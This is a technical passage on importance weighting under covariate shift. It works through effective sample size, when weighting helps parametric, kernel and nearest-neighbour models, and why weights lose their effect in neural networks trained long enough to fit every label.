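The effective size computed from a sample is finite even when the mean squared weight is infinite. To check for an infinite mean squared weight, the analyst can compute the effective size on larger and larger random subsets of the source and divide it by the size of each subset. This ratio settles near exp(−D₂) if the mean squared weight is finite and keeps falling if it is infinite.

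The most misleading case is a region that the source sample missed. Suppose again that a sample of 100 clinic patients happens to include nobody aged 65 or over. The table compares it with a sample that includes the expected two:

| | Two patients aged 65 or over | None |
|---|---|---|
| Effective size | 8 | 46 |
| Average weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| Estimated hospital error rate | 19% | 8% |

The effective sample size is six times higher in the sample that misses half of the target population. The formula includes only the weights of sampled patients, so the missing patients, who would have had the largest weights, do not lower the effective size. Metelli and colleagues use the same situation to prove that no estimator can avoid depending on d₂.

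Rescaling the weights hides their low average, but comparing the weighted sample with the target inputs still reveals the gap. If the analyst has a formula for w(x), its average over target inputs should also be close to the average of w(x)² over source inputs. Here the first is 13 and the second is 0.55. A fitted formula can only extrapolate to ages missing from the source sample, so agreement between the two averages would not prove that the source covers those ages.

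## Deciding whether to weight a parametric model

Weighting makes estimates noisier, so it is worth using in training only if it corrects an error that unweighted training would make. For a parametric model, which has a fixed number of parameters such as regression coefficients, this depends on whether the model is well-specified. If it is, unweighted training already finds the right parameters.

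### Why the true parameters win at every input

Suppose a model gives label y the probability p(y | x, θ), where θ stands for its parameters, and that some value θ* gives the true label distribution. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the observed label. At any single input x, the expected log loss of θ exceeds that of θ* by

Σ p(y | x, θ*) · log [p(y | x, θ*) / p(y | x, θ)]

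where the sum runs over the labels. This is the KL divergence between the true and predicted label distributions at x, and it is never negative. For example, if 30% of patients with a certain input are ill, predicting 30% has an expected log loss of 0.611, compared with 0.639 for predicting 20% and 0.632 for predicting 40%.

As with the cubic, the candidate that is best at every input is also best for any mix of inputs, so θ* minimizes both the source risk and the target risk. Feng and Tian (2024) give this proof in *Lecture 3*, a set of slides on transfer learning, and *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) makes the same point about regression.

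But other parameter values might fit the source equally well. If every clinic patient were 30 years old, many combinations of an intercept and an age slope would give the same predictions at the clinic but different predictions for 70-year-olds. Feng and Tian therefore also require the source risk to curve upwards around θ*, so that moving away from θ* in any direction raises the risk.

### Shimodaira's comparison of weights

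Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* shows that, in large samples, equal weights are best if the model is well-specified, and weighting by the density ratio is best if it is misspecified.

A regression line through the origin shows why equal weights win in the well-specified case. Let y = βx + noise, where the noise has variance 1 at every x, and give each example an arbitrary positive weight v(x). In large samples, the variance of the estimated slope is

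(1/n) · (source average of v(x)²x²) / (source average of v(x)x²)²

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at least 1/n divided by the source average of x², and equal weights reach that minimum. All the labels are equally noisy, so unequal weights give some examples more influence than their information justifies.

Now suppose the source inputs are normal with mean 0 and the target inputs are normal with mean 1, both with standard deviation 1. The density ratio is then w(x) = exp(x − ½). The excess target risk is the squared error beyond that of the best available slope. It equals the squared error in the slope times the target average of x², which is 2.

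- Without weights, the variance of the slope is 1/n, because x² averages 1 over the source. The expected excess target risk is 2/n.
- With weights, the source average of w(x)x² is 2 and that of w(x)²x² is 5e, or 13.6. The variance is 13.6/4 = 3.4 divided by n, and the expected excess target risk is 6.8/n.

Both methods converge to the correct slope, but weighted fitting needs 3.4 times as many examples to reach the same accuracy.

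### Fisher information and a limit for any method

Shimodaira's result applies to large samples and compares only weighted versions of the likelihood. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2024) extends it to finite samples and to all other methods. Maximum likelihood here means minimizing the unweighted log loss on source data.

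Their result uses Fisher information, the average curvature of the log loss at the true parameters. If the loss rises steeply as the parameters move away from their true values, a sample locates those values precisely. Let I_S be the Fisher information averaged over source inputs and I_T the same quantity for target inputs. With several parameters, both are matrices. The inverse I_S⁻¹, divided by n, is approximately the covariance of the parameter estimates, and I_T measures how much an error in the parameters costs on the target. Ge and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the excess target risk of unweighted maximum likelihood is at most of order

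Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

apart from a logarithmic factor. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the regression example, I_S is 1 and I_T is 2, so the trace is 2. In large samples the average excess log loss is half the trace divided by n. Squared error is twice the log loss here, apart from a constant, which gives 2/n as before.

They also prove a matching lower bound. For any method and a large enough n, some true parameter near a given point makes the expected excess risk at least Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n). This holds even for a method that knows the target's input distribution exactly. So without target labels, no way of weighting or matching inputs can improve on unweighted likelihood by more than a constant factor. The bound shows how the difficulty depends on the shift and the sample size, but its constant of 1/50 is 25 times smaller than the ½ that maximum likelihood achieves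 in large samples, so it does not rule out a method that is several times better.

Neither bound requires a limit on the density ratio. The next table gives the expected excess target risk multiplied by n for the one-slope regression with a standard normal source. Without a shift, this product would be 1.

| Target distribution | No weights | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 2 | 6.8 |
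| Mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 10 | About 30,000 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1.5 | 2.25 | Infinite |

Unweighted fitting works under these shifts because, if the model is well-specified, a slope estimated near 0 is also correct near 3. The assumption of correct specification replaces the overlap assumption.

### Conditions and three examples

The source information matrix must be invertible, so the source inputs must vary in every direction that affects the predictions. For linear regression with independent inputs centred on 0, the trace is the sum of each input's target variance divided by its source variance. Nine inputs with unchanged variances contribute 9 in total. A tenth with variance 0.01 in the source and 1 in the target contributes 100. An input that never varies in the source would make the trace infinite.

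The loss must also be smooth and, in the basic theorem, have a single minimum, and the sample must exceed a threshold. Ge and colleagues work out the threshold for three models with d inputs:

| Model | Shift | Trace | Sufficient sample size, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Normal inputs with standard deviation 1 move by a distance a and get standard deviation σ | a² + σ²d | d for a small shift, d³ for a large one |
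| Logistic regression | A sphere of inputs with radius √d moves by a distance r | About d + r² | d⁴(1 + r⁶) |
| Phase retrieval, where the label is the square of a linear function plus noise | The same as for logistic regression | About d + r² | d⁸(1 + r⁸) |

For ten inputs and r = 1, the last two thresholds are 20,000 and 200 million examples. Smaller samples may be enough, and Ge and colleagues say their threshold for logistic regression may not be tight. But a guarantee that requires 200 million examples is of little use to someone with 10,000. Phase retrieval also needs a relaxed version of the theorem, because reversing the sign of every coefficient leaves the square unchanged and so gives a second, equally good solution.

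In the logistic example, the sphere moves in a direction that does not affect the true label probabilities. The old and new spheres intersect only in a set of probability zero, so overlap fails completely and no density ratio exists. Unweighted fitting still works because the analyst assumes that the same logistic formula holds on both spheres, which the source data cannot confirm for the new inputs.

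### When the model omits a term

When a model is misspecified, unweighted fitting can converge to the wrong parameters. For this case, Ge and colleagues bound the excess risk of weighted likelihood by a term of order Tr(G H⁻¹)/n. H is the average curvature of the loss over the target. G is the average over the source of w(x)² times the outer product of the loss gradient with itself, so it grows quickly with large weights. If the model is well-specified, this trace is at least as large as the unweighted one (6.8 weighted and 2 unweighted in the example).

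The results that support weighting apply more narrowly than those that support unweighted fitting. The bound holds only if the weights have a maximum. The weights in the regression example have none, so the figure of 6.8 comes from Shimodaira's large-sample theory instead. Ge and colleagues prove that weighting is the best possible method, up to a constant, but only for specially constructed distributions and models.

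Suppose that the true relation in the regression example is y = βx + 0.1x² + noise, but the analyst still fits a line through the origin. In the source, positive and negative inputs cancel and the best slope is β. In the target, the average of x³ is 4 and that of x² is 2, so the best slope is β + 0.1 × 4/2 = β + 0.2. Unweighted fitting therefore has a permanent bias cost of 0.2² × 2 = 0.08. The omitted term also acts as extra noise, which raises the variance cost from 2/n to 2.3/n without weights and from 6.8/n to 8.2/n with them. The expected excess target risk is then:

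| Labelled source examples | No weights: 0.08 + 2.3/n | Weights: 8.2/n |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.126 | 0.164 |
| 74 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 200 | 0.092 | 0.041 |
| 1,000 | 0.082 | 0.008 |

By these formulas, weighting does better from about 74 examples. But the formulas are large-sample approximations, and 74 is not a large sample for the weighted fit, because the estimated slope is a ratio whose denominator, the weighted average of x², has a standard error of about 60% of its true value at that size. The actual crossing point could therefore be some distance from 74.

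If the analyst knows that the model is missing an x² term, adding it is better than weighting. The trace for the two-parameter model is 2/1 + 10/3 = 5.3, so its excess risk without weights is about 5.3/n, less than the 8.2/n of the weighted line. Adding the term also removes the error of 0.02 that even the best line has on the target.

But a curve this slight is hard to detect. With 74 examples, the estimated coefficient of x² has a standard error of 0.067, so a true value of 0.1 is only 1.5 standard errors from zero. It would take about 133 examples to put it two standard errors away. Comparing the weighted and unweighted slopes, as Solon and colleagues recommend, would take about 240. A small difference between the two slopes therefore doesn't show that the model is well-specified. If the sample is too small to tell, raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 is a compromise between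 weighting and not weighting.

### Are large models approximately well-specified?

Ge and colleagues argue that their assumption suits modern machine learning, because large models are expressive enough to come close to almost any true label distribution. The regression example gives this some support. The bias cost of unweighted fitting is proportional to the square of the omitted coefficient, so the sample size at which weighting starts to pay rises quickly as the coefficient shrinks:

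| Omitted coefficient of x² | Weighting wins from about |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74 examples |
| 0.05 | 250 examples |
| 0.01 | 6,000 examples |

Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues found a similar pattern in their Belgian school data. They repeated their analysis with maths scores, which they also had for the target students, so they could measure the errors. Their model, a sum of many regression trees, had a root-mean-square error of 51.53 without weights. Every weighted version did worse, including those that used only the inputs most informative about scores and those that compressed the inputs and capped extreme values. The unweighted model's prediction intervals contained 91% of the true scores, compared with 89% for the best weighted model. They conclude that, for a moderate shift and a flexible model, weighting added more error through variance than it removed by reducing bias.

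Simpler models can gain more from weighting. *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) reports that weighting improved linear models for filling in missing values, even when the model used to estimate the weights was mildly or moderately wrong. Weighting may not help even a linear model, though, because a few large weights can make the fit very noisy in a finite sample, as Zhang and colleagues note.

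The argument from expressiveness shows that a good set of parameters exists, but training may not find it. Most large models use regularization, which pulls the fit away from the true parameters. Suppose the true relation is exactly y = x + noise and the analyst minimizes the average squared error plus 0.1 times the squared slope. Even with unlimited data, weighting moves the fitted slope from 0.91 to 0.95 and reduces the excess target risk from 0.017 to 0.005. So weights can matter even for a well-specified model if the penalty does not shrink as the sample grows.

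A model with more parameters than training examples also falls outside the theorem, because the sample cannot determine all the parameters. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies this case for ridge regression, which penalizes the squared coefficients. It assumes that the true relation is linear and that the source inputs vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in very many others. If the target's total variation in the weak directions is no larger than the source's, ridge regression does about as well as without a shift. If the target's is much larger, the excess risk can shrink as slowly as 1/√n, so halving it can take four times as much data instead of twice as much.

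Tang and colleagues propose discarding the weak directions before fitting, without using importance weights. This restores the faster 1/n rate if the label depends mainly on the strong directions. For networks that fit every training label exactly, weights may have no effect. Ge and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover kernel regression either, because kernel regression has no fixed number of parameters. They cite a proof that unweighted fitting can be suboptimal there.

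Finally, a model may learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the source without determining it. In the earlier example with two measurements, the label depends only on the sign of the second. If the first has the opposite sign to the second in 99% of source cases but the same sign in every target case, a model that relies on the first has a source error of 1% and a target error of 100%. The model can represent the correct rule, but a sample of 100 source cases has a 37% chance of containing none that distinguish the two rules. If the sample does contain such cases, each gets a weight of 100, which makes the shortcut's failure obvious.

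### How a small source error grows

Even with unlimited data, unweighted training can choose a model with a large target error when another candidate has only a small error at every input. Suppose one candidate is wrong by 0.1 everywhere, so its average squared error is 0.01 on any distribution. Another is exactly right on 96% of source inputs and wrong by 0.5 on the other 4%, so its source error is also 0.01 (0.04 × 0.25). If all target inputs come from that 4%, in the same relative proportions, those inputs have a weight of 25 and the second candidate's target error is 0.25. Unweighted training will choose the second candidate if its source error is even slightly lower than the first's.

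Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, call this misspecification amplification. If some candidate is within ε of the truth at every input and no weight exceeds C, that candidate's squared target error is at most ε², but unweighted least squares can have a squared target error of almost Cε² even with infinite data. This is the main weakness in the claim about large models, because an error that is negligible in the source can matter in the target.

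Exact weights would select the right candidate in this example, but they require knowledge of the target inputs. Amortila and colleagues propose disagreement-based regression, which doesn't require that knowledge. It compares each candidate with every other, counting only the inputs where their predictions differ by at least some threshold, and chooses the candidate whose worst comparison is best. With a threshold of 0.3, only the 4% region counts when comparing the two candidates above. The second has the larger error there and can't offset it with its slightly better predictions elsewhere, so the method selects the first.

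In large samples, the method's squared error is proportional to ε² and does not depend on C. The threshold must be at least 3ε, but an extension handles the case where ε is unknown. The guarantee also assumes that one candidate is close to the truth everywhere, including where the source has few examples. An analyst who relies on a large model being approximately well-specified makes much the same assumption. Source data provide the least evidence for it in the regions that get the largest weights.

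## Whether kernel and other nonparametric methods need weights

Nonparametric methods such as kernel regression and nearest-neighbour classification have no fixed number of parameters and can fit almost any smooth relation. With or without weights, their estimates get closer to the true relation as data increases, wherever the source has inputs. But the estimates improve slowly where source examples are scarce, and most target inputs may lie there.

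### One penalty, three age groups

Kernel ridge regression chooses the function f that minimizes

(1/n) · Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ · ‖f‖²

The kernel determines the norm ‖f‖, which is usually larger for functions that vary more sharply, so a larger penalty λ gives a smoother fit. The solution is a sum of kernels centred on the source inputs, with coefficients α = (K + nλI)⁻¹y, where K is the matrix of similarities between those inputs.

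In the age example, let the kernel be 1 for two patients in the same group and 0 otherwise. The method then predicts each group's average label multiplied by share/(share + λ), where the share is the group's share of the source. Suppose the label is how far a patient's blood pressure is above normal, and every group averages 30 points. The predictions are:

| | No weights, λ = 0.02 | Weights, λ = 0.02 | No weights, λ = 0.0008 |
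|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 29.3 | 27.3 | 30.0 |
| 40 to 64 | 27.0 | 28.1 | 29.9 |
| 65 or over | 15.0 | 28.8 | 28.8 |

In the first column, the penalty causes a root-mean-square error of 2.6 points at the clinic but 10.7 at the hospital. A penalty that causes little error in the source can therefore be far too strong for the target.

Weights replace the source shares in the formula with target shares. Gogolashvili (2023), in *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Covariate and Target Shifts*, describes the general effect: the higher an example's weight, the less the method regularizes it. Dividing the whole penalty by 25 helps the oldest group just as much, without any weights. With no penalty, weights would change nothing, because each group's prediction would be its own average.

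Neither remedy adds older patients. If labels are equally noisy in all groups, unpenalized averages from 1,000 clinic patients are about as accurate for the hospital as averages from 112 hospital patients.

### The transfer exponent

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, study the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the majority label among the k closest labelled examples. Where source data are thin, the neighbours are far away and may have different label probabilities. The transfer exponent measures how thin the source gets. It is the smallest γ for which some positive constant C satisfies

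S(ball) ≥ C · r^γ · T(ball)

for every ball of radius r around a target input, with distances scaled so that the largest is 1.

If the density ratio has an upper bound, γ is 0. If target inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 and the source density is proportional to x², γ is 2. If source inputs fill a cube and target inputs lie on a plane through it, γ is 1, the difference in dimension, even though no density ratio exists. If source and target are swapped, γ is infinite, because most of the cube has no source data near it.

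The exponent γ can be finite when the second moment of the weights is infinite, as in the x² example. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022) point out in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* that the reverse can happen with two normal distributions that differ only in spread.

Suppose that target inputs have d dimensions and are spread fairly evenly, and that the label probability has smoothness α, where α = 1 means that its slope is bounded. Ignoring constants, n source examples are then worth

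n^(d₀/(d₀ + γ/α)), where d₀ = 2 + d/α

labelled target examples. The excess error is this number raised to the power −(β + 1)/d₀, where β is larger when label probabilities are rarely close to one half. For 10,000 source examples, two dimensions and α = 1:

| Transfer exponent γ | Equivalent target examples | Suitable number of neighbours k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,600 | 40 |
| 2 | 460 | 22 |
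| 4 | 100 | 10 |

The last column shows the nearest-neighbour equivalent of the smaller penalty. Where training data are sparse, averaging over 100 neighbours would include points too far from the target inputs.

Kpotufe and Martinet prove that no classifier can improve on this worst-case rate by more than a constant factor, even one built using both input distributions and therefore the exact weights. Unweighted nearest neighbours reach the rate with a suitable k. Weights could still reduce the error by a constant factor, or help with a particular source and target. The suitable k depends on γ, which the analyst doesn't know, but a version that sets k separately at each input comes within logarithmic factors of the rate without using γ.

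### Classes of limited flexibility

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, adapt the exponent to a fixed class of classifiers, such as linear separators. Their exponent ρ is the smallest number for which some constant C satisfies

C · (excess source error) ≥ (excess target error)^ρ

for every classifier in the class, where excess means relative to the best one in the class. With C = 1, an excess source error of 1% allows an excess target error of up to 1% if ρ = 1 and 10% if ρ = 2.

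If the same classifier is best in both populations, unweighted training on either the source labels or the target labels, whichever are more informative, achieves the best worst-case rate up to logarithmic factors. The distributions used to prove the lower bound share the same inputs and differ only in their labels, so knowing the density ratio does not help a learner. The usual importance weights therefore cannot improve the worst-case rate here either.

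Weighting may still help in a particular case. Hanneke and Kpotufe also show how to use unlabelled target data to choose a weighting from a fixed set that does nearly as well as the best in the set, provided the same classifier is best under all of them. The best weighting need not be the density ratio. If source inputs cluster around the true decision threshold, source examples can be more informative than target examples, yet the density ratio gives the smallest weights to the source examples closest to the threshold.

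### Kernel ridge regression when the ratio is bounded

Ma and colleagues assume that the true function f* belongs to the kernel's function class and that no weight exceeds B. They prove that unweighted kernel ridge regression has, with high probability, a squared target error of at most

4λB‖f*‖² + 80σ²B · (log n / n) · Σ μⱼ/(μⱼ + λB)

Here σ² measures the label noise, and the kernel's eigenvalues μⱼ show how easily it can fit increasingly complex patterns. The first term is the bias from the penalty, and the second is the effect of noise.

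The shift multiplies λ by B in both terms. Some extra smoothing is right for a region with fewer data, but a factor of B is too much. If the eigenvalues fall as 1/j², the best penalty is proportional to B^(−1/3), and the error to (B/n)^(2/3), apart from logarithms. For 10,000 source examples:

| Largest weight B | Equivalent target examples | Error relative to no shift | Best penalty relative to no shift |
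|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| 25 | 400 | 8.5 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 100 | 22 | 0.22 |

If the analyst kept the no-shift penalty when B = 25, the bound would be about 12 times its no-shift value instead of 8.5 times. Kernels with finitely many nonzero eigenvalues, such as polynomial kernels, do not need the adjustment because their recommended penalty does not depend on B.

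Ma and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no weighting can improve the worst-case rate. For example, if 1 in 25 source examples comes from the target population and the rest lie far away and provide no information about it, the largest weight is 25, and only 400 of the 10,000 examples are useful, however the analyst weights them. The loss is often smaller than in the worst case. In the blood pressure example, 1,000 clinic patients were as useful as 112 hospital patients, while dividing by B would give 40.

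The method works without individual weights if the penalty is suitable. But ordinary cross-validation on source data chooses a penalty that suits the source, so the analyst may still need the density ratio to tune it.

Capping the norm instead of penalizing it can fail under covariate shift. Without a shift, choosing the best-fitting function whose norm is no larger than that of the true function f* works as well as ridge regression. Ma and colleagues construct cases with a shift where the capped method's error is at least of order B³/n². If B grows as n^(2/3), this error does not shrink as n grows, while ridge regression's error falls as n^(−2/9). Good ridge fits in these cases have much larger norms than f*. However, B³/n² exceeds the optimal rate only when B is above about n^(4/7), or roughly 190 for 10,000 examples.

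### Unbounded ratios

When the weights have no upper limit but their second moment is at most V², Ma and colleagues fit the model with weights truncated at √(nV²). If the kernel's eigenfunctions are bounded, this achieves the best worst-case rate up to logarithmic factors, with V² in place of B. For 1,000 clinic patients the threshold is 114, so truncation would leave the largest weight, 25, unchanged.

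Their argument for unweighted ridge regression no longer seems to work here, but they do not prove that the unweighted method does worse. Feng, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift*, extend the analysis to other losses and call unweighted fitting suboptimal, based on a comparison of upper bounds. For a kernel with finitely many eigenvalues, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/3) without weights and as 1/n with them, ignoring logarithmic factors. But such a kernel gives a parametric model, and the earlier one-slope regression achieved a 1/n rate without weights even though its ratio was unbounded. The slower bound may therefore be due more to the proof than to the method.

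Feng and colleagues also ran simulations with 500 source examples and a sine curve as the true function. When the largest weight was about 4, weighted and unweighted fits had similar errors. In a second simulation with an unbounded ratio, weighting gave lower errors at every penalty they tried. The second simulation is a poor test of the theory, because the mean squared weight for its source and target, both normal distributions, is about 30,000, and at that value the bound gives no guarantee for 500 examples. It does suggest that weights can help in practice when source and target are far apart.

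They found a similar benefit on 900 raisin records with an artificial shift in one measurement. An unweighted support vector machine classified the target data poorly even at its best penalty. Weighting improved accuracy significantly, and truncating the weights improved it slightly more. Adjusting the penalty may therefore not be enough in a small sample, regardless of the convergence rates.

### Kernels that leave something out

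All the positive results for unweighted kernel regression assume that the kernel's class contains the true function. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) show in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that when it does not, the unweighted fit converges to the best approximation in the class under the source distribution, while the fit with density-ratio weights converges to the best approximation under the target distribution. This extends Shimodaira's result for parametric models to kernel regression.

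Suppose that a complication occurs only when a patient takes two drugs together, but the kernel allows only a separate effect for each drug. In the source, a quarter of patients take neither drug, a quarter take each one alone, and a quarter take both. In the target, 70% take both and 10% fall into each of the other three groups. Even with unlimited data, the unweighted fit has a mean squared error of 0.063 on the target, and weighting reduces it to 0.032. A kernel that allows the drugs to interact would remove the error without weights.

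Gogolashvili and colleagues give the example of using a kernel for smooth functions when the true function is not smooth. The problem is milder with a Gaussian kernel on a bounded region, because the kernel's functions can approximate even a sudden jump as closely as desired on average. The choice of weights then affects how fast the fit improves more than what it converges to. Gogolashvili and colleagues also show that clipping the weights at a suitable threshold can speed up convergence.

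A more flexible model removes the need for weights only under covariate shift. Gogolashvili notes that under label shift, the distribution of labels given inputs changes, so a larger function class cannot remove the bias.

### Results with estimated weights

Most of this theory assumes that the analyst knows the weights. Liu and colleagues (2026), however, obtained a near-optimal rate for kernel ridge regression with estimated, unbounded weights. They describe other recent results as more restrictive, because Xu and colleagues (2025) require very large weights to be exponentially rare and Gizewski and colleagues (2026) require a bounded ratio.

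Liu and colleagues' result also covers gradient descent with early stopping, where training time plays the role of 1/λ. By the same reasoning as for the penalty, unweighted gradient descent should often run longer under a shift. Their theorem shows that a weighted fit can still be accurate despite errors in the estimated weights, but it does not show that the weighted fit beats an unweighted one with a well-chosen penalty.

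An analyst with moderate weights and a flexible kernel should therefore adjust the penalty first. Truncated weights are worth trying when the ratio is very large or the kernel omits something important.

| Condition on the ratio | Condition on the model | Do weights help? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite transfer exponent; ratio may be unbounded | Smooth label probability, nearest neighbours | Not the worst-case rate, if k suits the shift | Kpotufe and Martinet |
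| Finite exponent for the class | Same classifier is best in source and target | Not the worst-case rate | Hanneke and Kpotufe |
| At most B | Kernel class contains the true function | Not the worst-case rate, if the penalty suits the shift | Ma and colleagues |
| Unbounded, finite second moment | Kernel class contains the true function | Truncated weights are near-optimal; no proof that unweighted ridge regression is worse | Ma and colleagues |
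| Moments of the weights do not grow too fast | Kernel class cannot approximate the true function closely | Yes, they lead to the best approximation for the target | Gogolashvili and colleagues |
| Unbounded and estimated, with enough finite moments | Smooth true function and relative ratio | Estimated weights can be near-optimal with enough unlabelled data | Liu and colleagues |

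## Why weights fade in neural networks and what restores them

In the age example, kernel ridge regression without a penalty gives the same predictions with or without weights. Something similar can happen in a large neural network, which can usually fit every training label. If training continues long after it fits them all, the weights may stop affecting its predictions.

### Two points and a growing slope

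Suppose a training set has two examples, one at x = −1 with label −1 and one at x = 1 with label 1. A linear classifier computes the score ax + b and predicts its sign. Any cut-off between −1 and 1 classifies both examples correctly, so the data are separable. An example's margin is its score times its label, so the margin is positive when the prediction is right.

Classification networks usually minimize cross-entropy, also called log loss. With two classes, it equals log(1 + exp(−margin)), which is close to exp(−margin) when the margin is large. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly changing the parameters in small steps. Because the loss never reaches zero, these steps keep making the scores larger.

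Multiplying an example's loss by w gives

w · exp(−margin) = exp(−(margin − log w))

A weight of 25 therefore has the same effect as subtracting log 25 = 3.2 from the margin. This shift matters a lot when margins are around 3 but very little when they are around 100.

Let the example at x = 1 have a weight of 25 and the other a weight of 1. For the loss exp(−margin) and very small steps starting from a = 1 and b = 0, the position of the cut-off has an exact formula. Training time in the table is the number of steps multiplied by their size:

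| Training time | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | −0.44 | −0.23 | −0.14 | −0.10 |

Weighting first moves the cut-off away from the heavily weighted example, but the cut-off then drifts back towards 0, where unweighted training puts it from the start. This midpoint is the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain why weights cannot change it in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* Giving an example a weight of 25 is equivalent to including 25 copies of it, and extra copies do not change its distance from the boundary.

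### Byrd and Lipton's experiments

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether practical networks behave this way. In their main experiment, they trained a network with five convolutional layers to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, with nine random starts for each ratio.

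Early in training, networks trained with more weight on dogs predicted "dog" more often. The differences then shrank, and for most weight ratios the final networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random start. The 82% figure is somewhat high by comparison because it uses majority votes over the nine starts, which average out some of the randomness. Flipping 5% of the training labels made little difference, since the network could still fit every label.

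The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognize whether two sentences have the same meaning. Such fine-tuning normally lasts three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights, the share of positive predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. Weights may therefore still matter in a model fine-tuned for the usual time. In a test with all ten CIFAR-10 classes, weighting for a shifted test set improved accuracy early in training, but the benefit later faded.

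Common additions to training had different effects:

| Addition | What it does | Effect of the weights after long training |
|---|---|---|
| L2 regularization | Penalizes the squared parameters | Partly restored |
| Dropout | Switches off half of the hidden units at random during training | Not restored |
| Batch normalization | Rescales the outputs of layers using averages over a small batch of examples | Partly restored |

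L2 regularization stops the parameters from growing without limit, but dropout does not. Byrd and Lipton tested batch normalization in a residual network and found that the importance weights had no lasting effect once they removed the normalization. They could not explain this, because the normalized network still produced very large scores.

### What determines the end of training

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that for any positive weights, a linear classifier trained on separable data approaches the maximum-margin direction at a rate of 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. This slow rate explains why the cut-off in the small example moved so little between times 10,000 and 1,000,000. Convergence is faster when the largest weights are on the examples nearest the boundary. If part of the data is not separable, the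 weights permanently affect the solution for that part.

If a neural network has no bias terms and separates the training data, the best solution under a vanishingly small regularization penalty has the maximum margin, regardless of the importance weights.

Xu and colleagues also give a bound that directly concerns covariate shift. For a network with H layers and any γ above zero, the target error is, apart from small terms, at most

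(1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) + C · √d₂ / (γ · H^((H − 1)/2) · √n)

where the sum includes only examples whose margin is below γ after rescaling the parameters to unit length. C is the length of the largest input, and d₂ is the mean squared density ratio. In the age example, √d₂ is 3.6. Training weights close to the density ratio can lower the bound by giving larger margins to the examples that count most in the sum. But a lower bound on the error guarantee does not prove a lower error, and their experiments used only small artificial data sets.

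*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to weights that change during training. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted training. The results cover many forms of distributionally robust optimization, which repeatedly raises the weights of the examples or groups with the highest loss.

Their argument is simplest for squared error and a linear model with more parameters than examples. Each gradient step adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters, so the total change is always a linear combination of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one combination fits all the labels. Training therefore reaches the same solution with or without weights, though by a different path. Zhai and colleagues confirmed this on six images of handwritten digits, where unweighted,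 weighted and robust training all reached the same parameters.

They prove a similar result for very wide networks with squared error. For classification without regularization, their proof covers only linear models. They acknowledge that ordinary networks may behave differently from very wide ones, and that the theory assumes training without early stopping.

The theorems also require every weight to stay above zero. A weight of zero removes an example from the training set, which can change the final model. Kernel mean matching gives many examples a weight of zero, so it could have a lasting effect even where moderate weights would not.

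### Early stopping and stronger regularization

Adding the penalty (λ/2) · (a² + b²) to the loss in the two-point example keeps the scores finite. With the same weight of 25, the cut-off ends at −0.54 for λ = 1, −0.36 for λ = 0.1 and −0.19 for λ = 0.001, so the penalty partly determines how far the weights move the boundary. Byrd and Lipton object to this because the density ratio can't be used to choose the right penalty. Early stopping has the same problem, since the cut-off depends on when training stops. An analyst can choose the penalty and the stopping time by weighted validation, but this makes training depend even more on a good estimate of target error.

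A small regularization penalty may not restore the effect of the weights. For wide networks with squared error, Zhai and colleagues prove that if regularized, weighted training still reaches a loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of unweighted, unregularized training by at most order √ε. In the experiment with six digits, a penalty of 0.1 had no visible effect on the final parameters. With a penalty of 10, the weighted and unweighted models remained different, but they no longer fitted the training labels.

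Evidence on early stopping is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that it improved the accuracy of weighted networks on two image data sets. Zhai and colleagues cite two benchmark studies from 2021 in which methods for handling shifts did not significantly outperform ordinary training on realistic tasks, even with early stopping.

### Losses that keep the weights' effect

Wang and colleagues instead change the loss, so that weights still matter after the network fits every label. For margins above 1, their loss is 1/margin^α. With α = 1, a weight of 25 gives

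25/margin = 1/(margin/25)

This is equivalent to dividing the margin by 25 instead of subtracting 3.2 from it, so the effect does not fade as the margins grow. In the two-point example, the cut-off settles at −0.49.

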